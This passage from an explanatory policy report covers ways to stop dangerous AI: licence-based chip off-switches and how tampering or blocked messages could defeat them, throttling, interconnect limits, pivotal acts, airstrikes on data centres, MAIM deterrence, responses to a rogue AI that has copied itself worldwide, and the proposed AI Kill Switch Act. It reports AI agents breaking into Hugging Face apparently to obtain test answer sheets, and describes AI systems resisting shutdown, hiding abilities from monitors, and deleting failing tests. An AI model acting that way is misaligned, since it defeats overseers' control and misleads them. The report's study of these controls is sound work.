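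3. If the authority approves, it signs a licence for each nonce and sends the licences back.
4. The block checks the signature with the public key. If the licence is valid, the block adds a set amount to its usage allowance, a counter that starts at zero whenever someone turns on the chip.
5. The block subtracts one from the allowance for each operation it performs.
6. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops performing its operation until it receives another valid licence.

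Each block would perform a simple operation that the chip needs, which Petrie calls essential logic. One block might add numbers, while another might send data left or right depending on the first digit of its address. If some blocks stopped, the chip's results would be wrong.

The nonce prevents a replay attack, in which an owner saves one valid licence and keeps reusing it. Each nonce has 128 bits, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ different values. If a million chips, each with 1,000 blocks, received two licences per block every day for five years, the chance that a new nonce would match an old one would still be less than one in 10²⁵.

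Engineers call this kind of mechanism a deadman's switch, because it acts when a signal stops. Petrie chose it because nobody can reliably send an "off" command to a chip that is offline, shielded and in an unknown location. An owner could defeat an ordinary remote switch by blocking the authority's messages, but blocking them would trigger a deadman's switch and stop the chip.

The large number of blocks also makes an attack harder. An attacker usually has to find only one weakness, but here would have to defeat most of the blocks on a chip without damaging the calculations they perform, and then do the same on every other chip. Petrie suggests mixing several types of block, including some that use no cryptography, so that one mathematical discovery would not unlock every block.

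Petrie mainly aims to stop a secret private project with a billion dollars from unlocking 10,000 chips or more. A hostile government would be harder to stop. Ansari thinks a state laboratory could probably tamper with individual chips but not with thousands of them, and worries more about somebody altering the design before manufacture. Ansari's standard is that tampering should leave evidence that inspectors can find, as in nuclear inspections, which is a more realistic goal than a chip that nobody can ever unlock.

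### What the switch would cost

Petrie estimates that a compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or just under 40,000 transistors. A chip with 10,000 of these circuits would use about 400 million transistors for them, which is about 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100.

Ansari considers 40,000 transistors per block a tight budget once engineers add protection against tampering. But if each block needed three times as many, 10,000 blocks would still take up only about 1.5 percent of the chip, so area is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Fitting the blocks into a crowded layout and convincing buyers that they do nothing else would be harder.

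Petrie estimates that a chip must send out about 10 kilobytes of data for each renewal. That is enough for roughly 600 nonces of 16 bytes each, but a chip with 10,000 blocks would need to send 160 kilobytes. Owners who keep a data centre off the internet to protect its secrets may object to sending even this much, since stolen information could leave with the nonces. At 160 kilobytes per renewal, one chip would need more than a million renewals to leak a 200-gigabyte model, but 10,000 chips together would need only 125 each. The concern is reasonable, though inspecting the outgoing data might reduce the risk.

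Engineers have already designed compact signature circuits and random number generators for other purposes. Petrie proposes a design that combines them but reports no test on a finished AI chip. Testing matters because a faulty block could disable a legitimate owner's chip. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing, about 1 percent of chips with 10,000 blocks would have at least one faulty block. Petrie expects manufacturers to handle these faults the way they handle faults in other parts of a chip.

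### Which emergencies it suits

The off-switch would work best against stolen or smuggled chips. The authority could disable them by no longer signing their licences, even without knowing where they were. The off-switch could also enforce a general halt if governments agreed on one.

A licence-based off-switch would stop chips more slowly than a cooperative building operator could. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, so that a broken network connection does not stop everyone's work. If the authority decided to stop renewing a licence just after issuing it, the chip could therefore run for days more, while an escaped system could copy itself in minutes. Shorter licences would stop a chip sooner but make legitimate users more vulnerable to a network failure. Each licence also allows a set number of operations, not hours, so an idle chip keeps its unused allowance. However, cutting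 the power would reset the allowance to zero, and nobody could restart the chip without a new licence.

The switch does not detect what a chip is being used for. A verified firm was renting the servers that ran Colgan and colleagues' cyber agent, so an authority would have kept renewing the licences until somebody discovered the agent. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji write in *AI Kill Switches* that officials have to use what they know about an incident to choose the least disruptive measure that would end it. Officials who knew only that a dangerous system was running somewhere would have to either wait or withhold licences from many innocent users.

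Petrie suggests that later versions could use licences for particular models or approved kinds of work. That would help with the cyber agent, but the blocks would then have to identify the model, which is much harder than checking a signature. He does not say who would sign the licences, although acceptance of the switch could depend on fears of foreign control and stolen signing keys.

### Licences in firmware

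Before designing the security blocks, Petrie proposed putting the licence check in firmware, the built-in software that starts a device and controls its hardware, because many chips already have security features that firmware could use. The H100, for example, checks at startup that its firmware carries a valid signature. Petrie considers a firmware licence check the fastest way to introduce an off-switch.

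A firmware licence does not require a constant internet connection. In the version *Resourced Authority* (2026) describes, a signed licence contains a usage budget and an expiry date, and the device checks both by itself. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that someone could physically deliver a renewal to a site with no connection.

An off-switch could also slow a chip instead of stopping it completely. In a scheme from the research organisation RAND, which Ansari summarises, an AI chip with an expired licence would fall to 1 percent of its normal performance. RAND compared this to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that lets companies unlock features in processors. Customers therefore already know hardware that does less without a licence, though they buy those features by choice.

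Firmware's weakness is that a single check may protect the whole chip, and a method of bypassing it may work on every chip of that model. Existing security features mainly protect cloud customers from one another, and RAND found that they do not protect the chip from anyone who physically has it. Firmware licences are therefore a sensible first step for companies that generally obey the law, but a poor defence against a well-funded smuggler.

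### Limits on connections between chips

Chips that train a large model together have to exchange a lot of data. After each training step, they share gradients, the numbers used to adjust the model's weights. A set of gradients can be as large as the model, which is about 200 gigabytes for a model with 100 billion weights. By comparison, a written answer of 1,000 tokens takes up only a few kilobytes.

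Scher and Thiergart propose using this difference. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to anything outside the group. The group can answer questions, because sending text takes little bandwidth, but it cannot usefully join other groups to train a large model. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could build this with minor changes to existing technology, as long as inspectors had physical access to the chips.

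How slow the outside connection must be depends on the training method. A proposal that Ansari describes would limit it to less than 1 gigabyte per second. At that limit, a 200-gigabyte exchange takes a little over three minutes, which is far too slow for a training run that needs one every few seconds. But the computers training one model, INTELLECT-1, synchronised only once every 38 minutes, so a three-minute exchange would add only a small delay. At 1 megabyte per second, the same exchange would take more than two days, but text could still get through.

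Start-ups have used such methods to train models with up to 10 billion weights across several continents, but it is unclear whether they would work for the largest models. If they do, connection limits will have to become much stricter. Even strict limits would not stop a dangerous model that already exists, because they are designed to let chips keep running models that answer questions.

### Slowing AI instead of stopping it

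An off-switch disables a chip for every purpose. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, propose a graded response for cases in which officials only suspect a system. The chip would keep working, but parts of its memory system would be slowed down. Language models depend heavily on these parts because the models constantly move weights and other data.

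A language model first reads the whole prompt (prefill), then writes its answer one token at a time (decode). Ma and Forzani simulated both stages on an Nvidia A100, reducing one resource at a time, down to an eighth of its normal level. For delay, they increased the waiting time eightfold. They then selected four mechanisms. Two act on the speed of the L2 cache, a fast data store that the whole chip shares, and one acts on the cache's size. The fourth acts on the smaller memories inside each of the chip's processing units.

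| What the mechanism does | Loss of speed when reading the prompt | Loss of speed when writing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks the usable L2 cache | 80% | 3% |
| Delays each request to the L2 cache | 3% | 80% |
| Limits how often the L2 cache can respond | 66% | 19% |
| Limits access to the smaller memories | 63% | 17% |

A controller would have to combine at least two mechanisms to slow both stages severely. Each mechanism would add at most about 10,000 one-bit storage cells, a negligible number on a modern chip. In tests, the three mechanisms that slow prefill most took full effect after 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles. Ma and Forzani convert 80,000 cycles to about 50 milliseconds, but at the chip's stated speed of 1,410 megahertz it is about 57 microseconds.

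They also tested six programs unrelated to language models, including graphics and scientific calculations. These slowed down much less than the AI work, except for one physics simulation that relies on the same small memories. Turning off some of the chip's processing units slowed nearly everything. The mechanisms can therefore spare much of the other work on a shared chip, but they cannot slow a dangerous language model without also slowing a harmless one on the same chip, such as a hospital's.

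An 80 percent loss of speed makes a task take five times as long. That might give investigators five hours instead of one, but an operator with five times as many chips could make up for it. The slowdown also wouldn't do much to stop a model from copying its weights to another machine, because the server's network equipment and ordinary processors do most of the copying. Ma and Forzani argue that someone could restore the speed only by switching to a weaker model, which would also reduce the danger. This is plausible if the other chips are slowed as well.

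Their results come from a simulator, and newer chips may respond differently. They also leave it to others to detect the danger and send the chip a signed command, which an owner might block. Petrie's deadman's switch avoids that problem. A chip that slowed down automatically when its licence expired would combine the two ideas, much as RAND's scheme does.

### Which mechanisms are ready

Ansari reviewed the literature in April 2026 and rated 20 ways of controlling AI hardware. In these ratings, a "near-term" mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research. One that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and there is no clear way to build a "speculative" one.

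| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Cloud companies refusing access, export controls, physical inspections | Currently deployable |
| Software that estimates where a chip is | Near-term |
| Connection limits imposed outside the chip | Near-term |
| Off-switches such as Petrie's | Requires R&D |
| Licences that hardware enforces | Requires R&D |
| Connection limits built into the chip | Speculative |

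Firmware licences fall somewhere between Ansari's near-term and R&D categories. Ansari thinks engineers could soon build remote checks using chips' existing security features, but that checks able to withstand a hostile government need much more work. Ma and Forzani published their design three months after the review, and by Ansari's definitions it would also require R&D.

These ratings come from published work, and where sources disagreed Ansari took the more cautious view. Companies may be further along than they admit. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require a way to track where advanced chips are. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called such requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could track the chips, according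 to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and has not confirmed his account. Ansari had already rated location tracking as near-term, so Foster's account is weak evidence about off-switches.

### How long it would take to replace older chips

Even a finished off-switch would work only on chips that contained it. Suppose that every new AI chip has one from today, that nobody retires older chips, and that the world's total AI compute triples each year. After two years, total compute would be nine times today's, with older chips providing one ninth of it and chips with the switch providing the rest, about 89 percent.

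Threefold growth matches Epoch AI's estimate that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Growth now seems slower. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, compared with roughly six times in 2023. If sales keep growing at that rate, the total stock will soon grow at about the same rate. The share of compute with the switch would then be 84 percent after two years (1 - 1/2.5²) and 99 percent after about five.

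The remaining 16 percent would be all the AI compute that exists today, still running without off-switches. That would be enough to run today's most capable models, and probably better ones as developers learn to do more with the same hardware.

The calculation also assumes that the switch is ready now. If companies need 18 months to four years to develop it, as Aarne and colleagues estimated, and compute keeps growing by a factor of 2.5 each year, the stock of chips without a switch will be 4 to 39 times as large as today's by the time the first chip with one appears.

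Not every manufacturer would take part. If only Nvidia did, and it kept supplying about 60 percent of new compute, chips with the switch would provide about half of total compute after two years instead of 84 percent. American rules would not cover Chinese manufacturers. Retiring older chips as they become too expensive to run would raise the share with the switch, but owners may sell them instead of destroying them.

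One way to add an off-switch to older chips is to attach a separate secure processor that controls what the AI chip can do and disables it if someone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Someone would first have to find each chip and gain access to it, so governments would still need a register and inspections for older hardware even if every new chip had an off-switch.

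## Disabling hardware that belongs to others

An off-switch works only in chips whose makers agree to build it in. Some writers have proposed ways for a company or a government to disable other hardware, such as a rival's servers or a data centre in a country that refuses to cooperate. The proposals range from one developer disabling every other developer's hardware to states bombing data centres abroad. Supporters usually distinguish these plans sharply from vigilantism, but the difference is clearer in some cases than in others.

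### Pivotal acts

A pivotal act is a single action, usually imagined as done with a powerful AI, that would stop everyone else from building dangerous AI. In the version that concerns hardware, a company builds a safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can, and uses it to disable every other developer's machines. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrew Critch wrote that he had heard dozens of people argue for this. Some were joking, but at least a dozen meant it. He reconstructed their reasoning in three steps:

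1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it very carefully with human values.
2. If the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that kills everyone.
3. The first group should therefore use its AGI to destroy the other groups' hardware.

Critch accepts the first two steps, except that he would say "the world" lets other projects continue, because the first group is not the only one that can stop them. He rejects the third step for the same reason. A company close to AGI will already have developed surprising abilities, which it can demonstrate to influential people who had doubted the danger. Those people can then help bring in regulation. The argument for a pivotal act leaves them out because it assumes that a company acts alone at the last minute.

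He also thinks such a plan does harm even if nobody carries it out. The company would have to hire people who could tolerate hostility towards the rest of the world, and other institutions would not want to work with them. New recruits who disagreed would face suspicion. Competitors would hear of the plan from people who changed jobs, fear for their property and even their safety, and take more risks to get ahead. If the company gained the power to act, its staff would feel pressure to use it before a rival could stop them. They would also be trusting a dangerous operation to an AGI that might be deceiving them.

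Critch wants humanity to have ways of disabling hardware in an emergency, for instance if an AGI escapes onto the internet, but he does not want AGI developers to plan and build them. His follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, suggests that many people and institutions could achieve the same result through several separate acts. This would take more coordination but less extreme risk-taking.

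One reader of Critch's follow-up paraphrased Yudkowsky as replying that any act big enough to work is outside the range of policies that politicians and the public currently find acceptable, including Critch's own example, a kind of immune system against dangerous AI. Another reader saw a trade-off between technical ability and political power, in which an unlimited amount of either would be enough but any realistic plan needs some of both.

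Events since then have partly supported Critch. In 2026, AI agents broke into outside companies, and US lawmakers have been discussing emergency shutdown powers, which is roughly the reaction he hoped for. But no government has agreed to halt advanced AI, so a supporter of pivotal acts can still argue that outsiders move too slowly.

A company that carried out a pivotal act would be a vigilante, since it would be using force without legal authority. Unlike an arsonist, it might succeed, because it would stop every developer at once. That answers Yudkowsky's point that stopping one company is useless, but the unilateralist's curse still applies. The company would also gain a monopoly on the world's most powerful technology, which is a good reason to distrust its judgement that the act was necessary.

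### Airstrikes to enforce a treaty

In March 2023 Yudkowsky wrote an essay for *Time* calling for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. States would shut down the largest clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold, and lower the limit on computing power over the years. If a country outside the agreement built such a cluster, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

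Some people accused him of calling for violence, and others thought he wanted nuclear strikes. He answered both charges in posts collected in *Eliezer had a response on twitter to the criticism*. He meant conventional strikes, and he supports the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. But he did mean that the allies should strike even if the other country had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them. He wants them to say so well in advance, because he thinks unclear intentions helped start both world wars.

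His argument about violence relied on the same distinction between lawful and private force as his later case against sabotage. He wrote that every law ultimately rests on force, but that a man who shoots a councillor over a planning rule cannot say the councillor was being violent too.

This distinction works well for countries that sign the treaty and less well for those that do not. The UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against each other. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* lists three exceptions: the affected state consents, the Security Council authorises the action, or a state defends itself against an actual or imminent armed attack. A country that signed a treaty permitting strikes on its own illegal data centres would have consented, though lawyers might argue about whether it could withdraw that consent. A country that never signed would not have consented,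 and the Security Council is unlikely to authorise a strike on it because any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. That leaves self-defence, but building a data centre is not an armed attack on any ordinary reading, even if other countries believe that it will lead to their destruction.

Readers of the essay noticed the same problem in an online discussion, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. One objected that attacking countries that had not signed a treaty went well beyond enforcing it. Another pointed out that no nuclear non-proliferation agreement had committed its members to bomb anyone they suspected of having a reactor, yet nuclear weapons spread much less than many experts had feared.

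Yudkowsky concedes that striking a non-signatory would be "extraordinary". He cites Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent, arguing that without it Iraq might have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait. The precedent is weaker than he suggests, because the Security Council condemned the attack unanimously and the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer later concluded that it drove Iraq to start a secret and more determined weapons programme.

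A coalition of governments that bombed such a data centre would be enforcing a rule that its target had never accepted, though it would not be a vigilante in the strict sense. Unlike a lone attacker, the coalition would have needed several governments to agree, and would have given the target a public warning and a chance to comply.

In March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. This is believed to be the first direct military attack on a US "hyperscaler", a company that runs cloud computing on a vast scale (Moffet and Travers, *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, 2026). Iran was in conflict with the United States and was not trying to stop AI, but the attack raised the question of what legal protection people inside a data centre have, which Yudkowsky's plan would also raise. Civilians lose their legal protection only while they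 take a direct part in hostilities. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), leaves open whether working at a data centre with both civilian and military users could count as direct participation.

### Rivals who threaten each other's projects

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rival states can restrain each other without a treaty. A state racing to build superintelligence might lose control of it and endanger every other state, or keep control and become strong enough to dominate them. Its rivals therefore have a reason to disable the project before it is finished. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which the threat of retaliation keeps nuclear powers from attacking each other. It argues that MAIM already exists, since large AI projects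 are easy to find and hard to defend.

They reject a voluntary moratorium because, they say, armies want the abilities it would forbid and nobody could verify that other countries were complying. They also reject a government project to build superintelligence first, modeled on the Manhattan Project, arguing that it would be visible to satellites and would provoke the attacks it was meant to make irrelevant.

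The threatened responses form a ladder that leads from spying through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to military strikes, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider probably unnecessary. They propose several ways to keep a dispute from climbing it:

- rivals would tell each other in advance what would trigger each step;
- they would build large data centres far from cities;
- inspections would help them tell a dangerous project from a data centre that serves ordinary customers;
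- they would agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972;
- they could set up joint off-switches, so that several states could stop a project together.

The main trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop the next generation of AI without human researchers.

### Whether such threats would work

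A state can respond to a recursion only if it notices one. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the theory assumes. A state could miss a breakthrough and act too late, or attack over a breakthrough that never happened. David Abecassis, who also worked on the halting proposals of Barnett and colleagues, adds that a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that it would take months or years according to most projections, and that inspections would let states agree on earlier triggers. Such inspections require a good deal of trust, and governments that let each other's inspectors into their most secret laboratories would already have much of what they need for a treaty.

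Wildeford also criticizes the proposal in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. He and Oscar Delaney doubt that either the United States or China could gain a decisive lead, because the two countries are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one.

Even perfect detection might not be enough to deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND point out that a state that gives up its project loses it, and a state that suffers sabotage loses it too, so the state may as well try. A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) helps to show how much this matters. It concerns a nuclear first strike, which is worthwhile only if

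π*V* > (1 − π)*D* + *I*

where π is the chance of success, *V* the value of winning, *D* the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and *I* the cost of the attempt. If *V* is 100, *D* is 1,000 and *I* is 1, the attacker needs a chance of success above 91 percent. Without retaliation, 1 percent is enough. The paper argues that a race to AGI has no such retaliation, because nobody could punish a winner that dominated every field. Holding back offers no safety either, since a state that did so would suffer as well if the winner's AI went wrong.

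The formula supports Rehman when applied to sabotage. If a sabotaged state loses only what it spent, *D* is zero, and rivals would have to reduce the state's chance of success below 1 percent to make racing not worthwhile. The numbers are invented and leave out the risk of losing control of one's own AI, which might deter a cautious government. But they suggest that sabotage would deter racing only if it were almost certain to succeed or came with further penalties, such as military action, which are the penalties most likely to start a war.

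Hendrycks and Khoja think this judges MAIM by the wrong standard, because MAIM is meant to prevent a project from succeeding, not to punish it afterwards. They argue that the threats help even if a rival goes ahead, because the rival would have to spend money on protection and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. That may be true, but a well-protected rival creates a new danger. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be "dangerously unstable". Hendrycks and colleagues also want strong security to keep model weights away from terrorists, but it is hard to see how a laboratory could shut out skilled criminals and remain vulnerable to a foreign intelligence service.

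Rehman and colleagues also worry that a state with poor intelligence might attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this danger comes from the race, and that agreed steps would reduce it. They are right that states would spy on and sabotage each other even without any theory. But a government that has publicly promised to act at a certain point will find it harder to wait when the evidence is doubtful.

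The legal case for sabotage weakens as the attacks escalate. Some lawyers argue that carefully limited hacking of a rival's AI development does not amount to force under the UN Charter, but a missile strike obviously does. Rehman and colleagues call the threats "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance is the real aggression and that sabotage is a form of self-defence. They expect norms to change as governments understand the stakes. Until then, each side could claim self-defence against the other, and because no court could quickly decide between them, the saboteur would judge its own case, as a vigilante does.

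### The dispute over Chinese data centres

In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security published a report by Jacob Stokes, who had worked on national security under President Obama. CNAS (2026) assumes that AGI will arrive, without predicting whether it will, and examines what this would mean for competition between the United States and China. Stokes recommended that officials rehearse how and when the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI first. The recommendation attracted little attention until the press reported that the options included bombing. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026), published in September, was one such report.

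Stokes also wanted contact with China about AI, and the measures he discussed started with diplomacy. According to 蕃新聞's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026), a report on a Taiwanese news site, he acknowledged that bombing could escalate into all-out war with China. The arms analyst William Hartung, who works for a Washington watchdog group called the Project on Government Oversight, thought it reckless to risk war between nuclear powers because a data centre might be used for AGI. Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, wrote that China should treat such an attack as a declaration of war and strike back at American bases and the mainland United States. Hu does not speak for the Chinese government. He said his aim was deterrence, but each side's threats gave the other a reason to make threats too. At the time, the two governments were preparing their first formal talks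 on AI safety.

Other analysts think a preventive war is unlikely. Zachary Burdette and colleagues, in an article that RAND summarised, list it among six ways AI could lead to war, but conclude that leaders usually try to manage crises and that nuclear weapons discourage attacks. If they are right, MAIM is less dangerous than its critics fear but less effective, because a rival has little reason to believe a threat that leaders are unlikely to carry out.

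Some RAND researchers prefer strategies that don't rely on such threats. Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to prepare for whatever happens, without trying to win the race or slow it, by making its AI systems harder to disrupt and finding ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. Such a strategy requires no attack on anyone's property. It makes sense if the main danger is a stronger rival, but it offers much less to someone who expects a superintelligence to escape everyone's control.

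### A system that has already spread

Bombing a data centre is pointless if the AI is no longer there. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, considers a system that has copied itself around the world and is about to cause a catastrophe. Vermeer chose three responses that the United States could in theory carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. He left out cutting the power to data centres, which is too local, and military strikes, which he thought would be difficult to carry out worldwide. He told Vox that in discussions of such scenarios "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without thinking them through.

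| Option | What it might achieve | Likely collateral damage |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions in space | Disable some of the electronics and power supplies the AI depends on | Widespread loss of electricity and communications, and a risk of nuclear war |
| Global internet shutdown | Slow the AI's spread and make it harder for copies to work together | Severe disruption to finance, public safety and other essential services |
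| Specialised AI programs that attack the rogue AI | Take computing power away from it or delete its copies | Less than the other two, unless the programs themselves get out of control |

Nobody can say how much hardware a pulse would disable, because buildings and devices vary widely in how much protection they give, and only a real explosion would settle the question. The pulse would also have to harm the AI more than it harmed people. If the AI had backups or protected machines, it could recover while its opponents had no power or telephones. Other nuclear states might also mistake the explosions for the start of an attack on them. Vermeer concludes that officials who know which machines to target would do better to cut the power to a data centre or a region.

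The internet has no central switch, so shutting it down would require many companies and governments to act together. A capable AI might still find ways to communicate that people do not normally use. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to find and remove every copy without using the internet to coordinate.

Vermeer considers the AI programs more promising but highly speculative. He describes "digital vermin", which would multiply across computers and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs, and "hunter/killer AI", which would search for and delete the rogue AI's copies. A hunter/killer program restricted enough to stay under human control might be too limited to win, but one with as much freedom as its opponent could become another rogue AI. Hunter/killer AI could have the advantage of running on whole data centres, whereas the rogue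 AI might have to steal computing power from many scattered machines.

He suggests combining the options, with the pulse as the last resort, but doubts that even this would be enough. He advises preventing such a crisis and agreeing on plans with other countries beforehand in case prevention fails. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which participants played senior US officials during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants also stressed plans and resilience that a country has to build before the attack.

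Nearly all the machines that Vermeer's options would damage, disconnect or invade belong to people who have done nothing wrong, and many are in countries where the United States has no authority. An American president might plead necessity, as some protesters do in court, and could cite a far more immediate danger than they can, but necessity is hard to claim for a measure that would probably not work. Plans made in advance would ease the legal problem as well as the practical one, because each government could then order shutdowns on its own territory under its own laws.

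## Laws that would let a government order a shutdown

Governments can already stop some AI systems under laws written for other purposes, such as export controls and civil emergencies. Most of these laws are poorly suited to an AI system that has escaped its operator's control, and in 2026 members of the US Congress introduced several bills to address this. None had passed by the end of November.

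### Powers that US officials already have

Colgan and colleagues found that American officials could not lawfully cut power to a runaway AI system fast enough, and in practice would have to go to court if companies refused to act. One reason is that US electricity law exists mainly to keep the power on. The Federal Power Act lets the Energy Department order companies to generate or deliver electricity during a shortage. Since 2015 it has also let the department order emergency measures once the president declares that an attack or a solar storm threatens the grid. This power might cover an AI system that attacked the grid, but not one that was extorting money from hospitals.

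A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, and without hearing the other side if delay would cause irreparable harm. In April 2011, a court in Connecticut used one against Coreflood, malicious software on more than two million computers. The order let the Justice Department take over the servers that controlled Coreflood and send the infected machines a command to stop running it. Investigators had plenty of time to prepare their case because criminals had been using Coreflood for nearly a decade. They would have much less time with an AI agent that could copy itself in minutes.

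Other laws might help in particular cases. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) looked for laws the government could use to track and license advanced AI. They considered the Defense Production Act, the export control regulations and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act among the most promising, but thought a robust system would almost certainly need new legislation. These laws are even less suited to an emergency shutdown. The Defense Production Act mainly lets the president require companies to fill government orders first and demand information from industry. The emergency powers act lets him block transactions with a foreign element after he declares an emergency over a threat from abroad, so it may not cover an American model on American servers.

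Export controls are the one power the government has used to shut down an AI model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national. The order applied inside the United States too, even to Anthropic's foreign employees, because US law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export wherever it happens. War on the Rocks, a website on defence policy, reports that the letter came from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and required a licence for any such access. Anthropic could not check the nationality of all its users, so it had to cut off everyone.

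Rozenshtein considers the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. According to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), he argues that the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent rules for when to use it.

Export controls also have a practical weakness if an AI agent escapes its operator, because they restrict whom a company may supply and the agent could keep running without being supplied to anyone. A company that could verify its users' citizenship could also comply with an export-control order while keeping the model running for Americans.

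### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

The most detailed proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would let the secretary of homeland security, acting through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency, order a shutdown.

The bill covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. If a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second costs $2 an hour, $100 million buys about 7 × 10²⁵ operations. The earlier example, a model with 100 billion weights, took 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train. That would cost about $8 million, so the bill would not cover it. As developers learn to do more with less computing power, increasingly capable models will fall below the threshold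 unless the department changes it.

To qualify, a company must also operate such a system or a product that incorporates one, offer it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and, with its affiliates, have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts purely personal, academic and non-commercial use. The department would have to update these definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that.

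Companies that meet the conditions would have to be able to stop the model from answering, end all users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version.

Four kinds of "covered incident" would allow an emergency order:

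- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- it conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it causes a "loss-of-control scenario", in which it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

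The bill gives examples of this last kind, such as a system that changes its own safety restrictions or gains access to its own weights without permission. Its definition doesn't require any harm, so it is much broader than the one Colgan and colleagues take from the research organisation RAND, which requires unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. For example, a coding agent that deletes a failing test when its user asked it to fix the program is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. Officials could therefore act before a dangerous system hurt anyone, but companies might also have to report many trivial failures.

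A company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. That deadline leaves time for a useful investigation but is far too slow for an emergency, so the department would have to find out about a spreading AI system in some other way.

Before issuing an order, the secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, then determine that a covered incident "has occurred". A credible warning of an imminent one would not be enough. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and activity records, notify users where possible, and confirm compliance to the department. Officials would then verify compliance, by inspection if necessary, and report to Congress.

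The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days from the date of the order to challenge it in the federal appeals court in Washington, DC.

Breaking the ordinary rules could bring fines of $2 million a day, and violating the emergency provisions $20 million a day. At the higher rate, 25 days of defiance would cost a year's revenue for a company that barely met the bill's revenue threshold, and 1 percent of a year's revenue for one that earned $50 billion. The secretary could impose these fines only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, so they would be more useful for deterring violations than for speeding up compliance in a crisis. To compel a company that refused, the secretary would have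 to ask the attorney general to sue, though the bill would give the government a much clearer case than it would have otherwise.

### The Hugging Face break-in as a test case

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when agents built on them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that the incident involved two of OpenAI's most advanced models and that the company called it "unprecedented". Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* repeated the early explanation that the agents were trying to get the answer sheets for the test.

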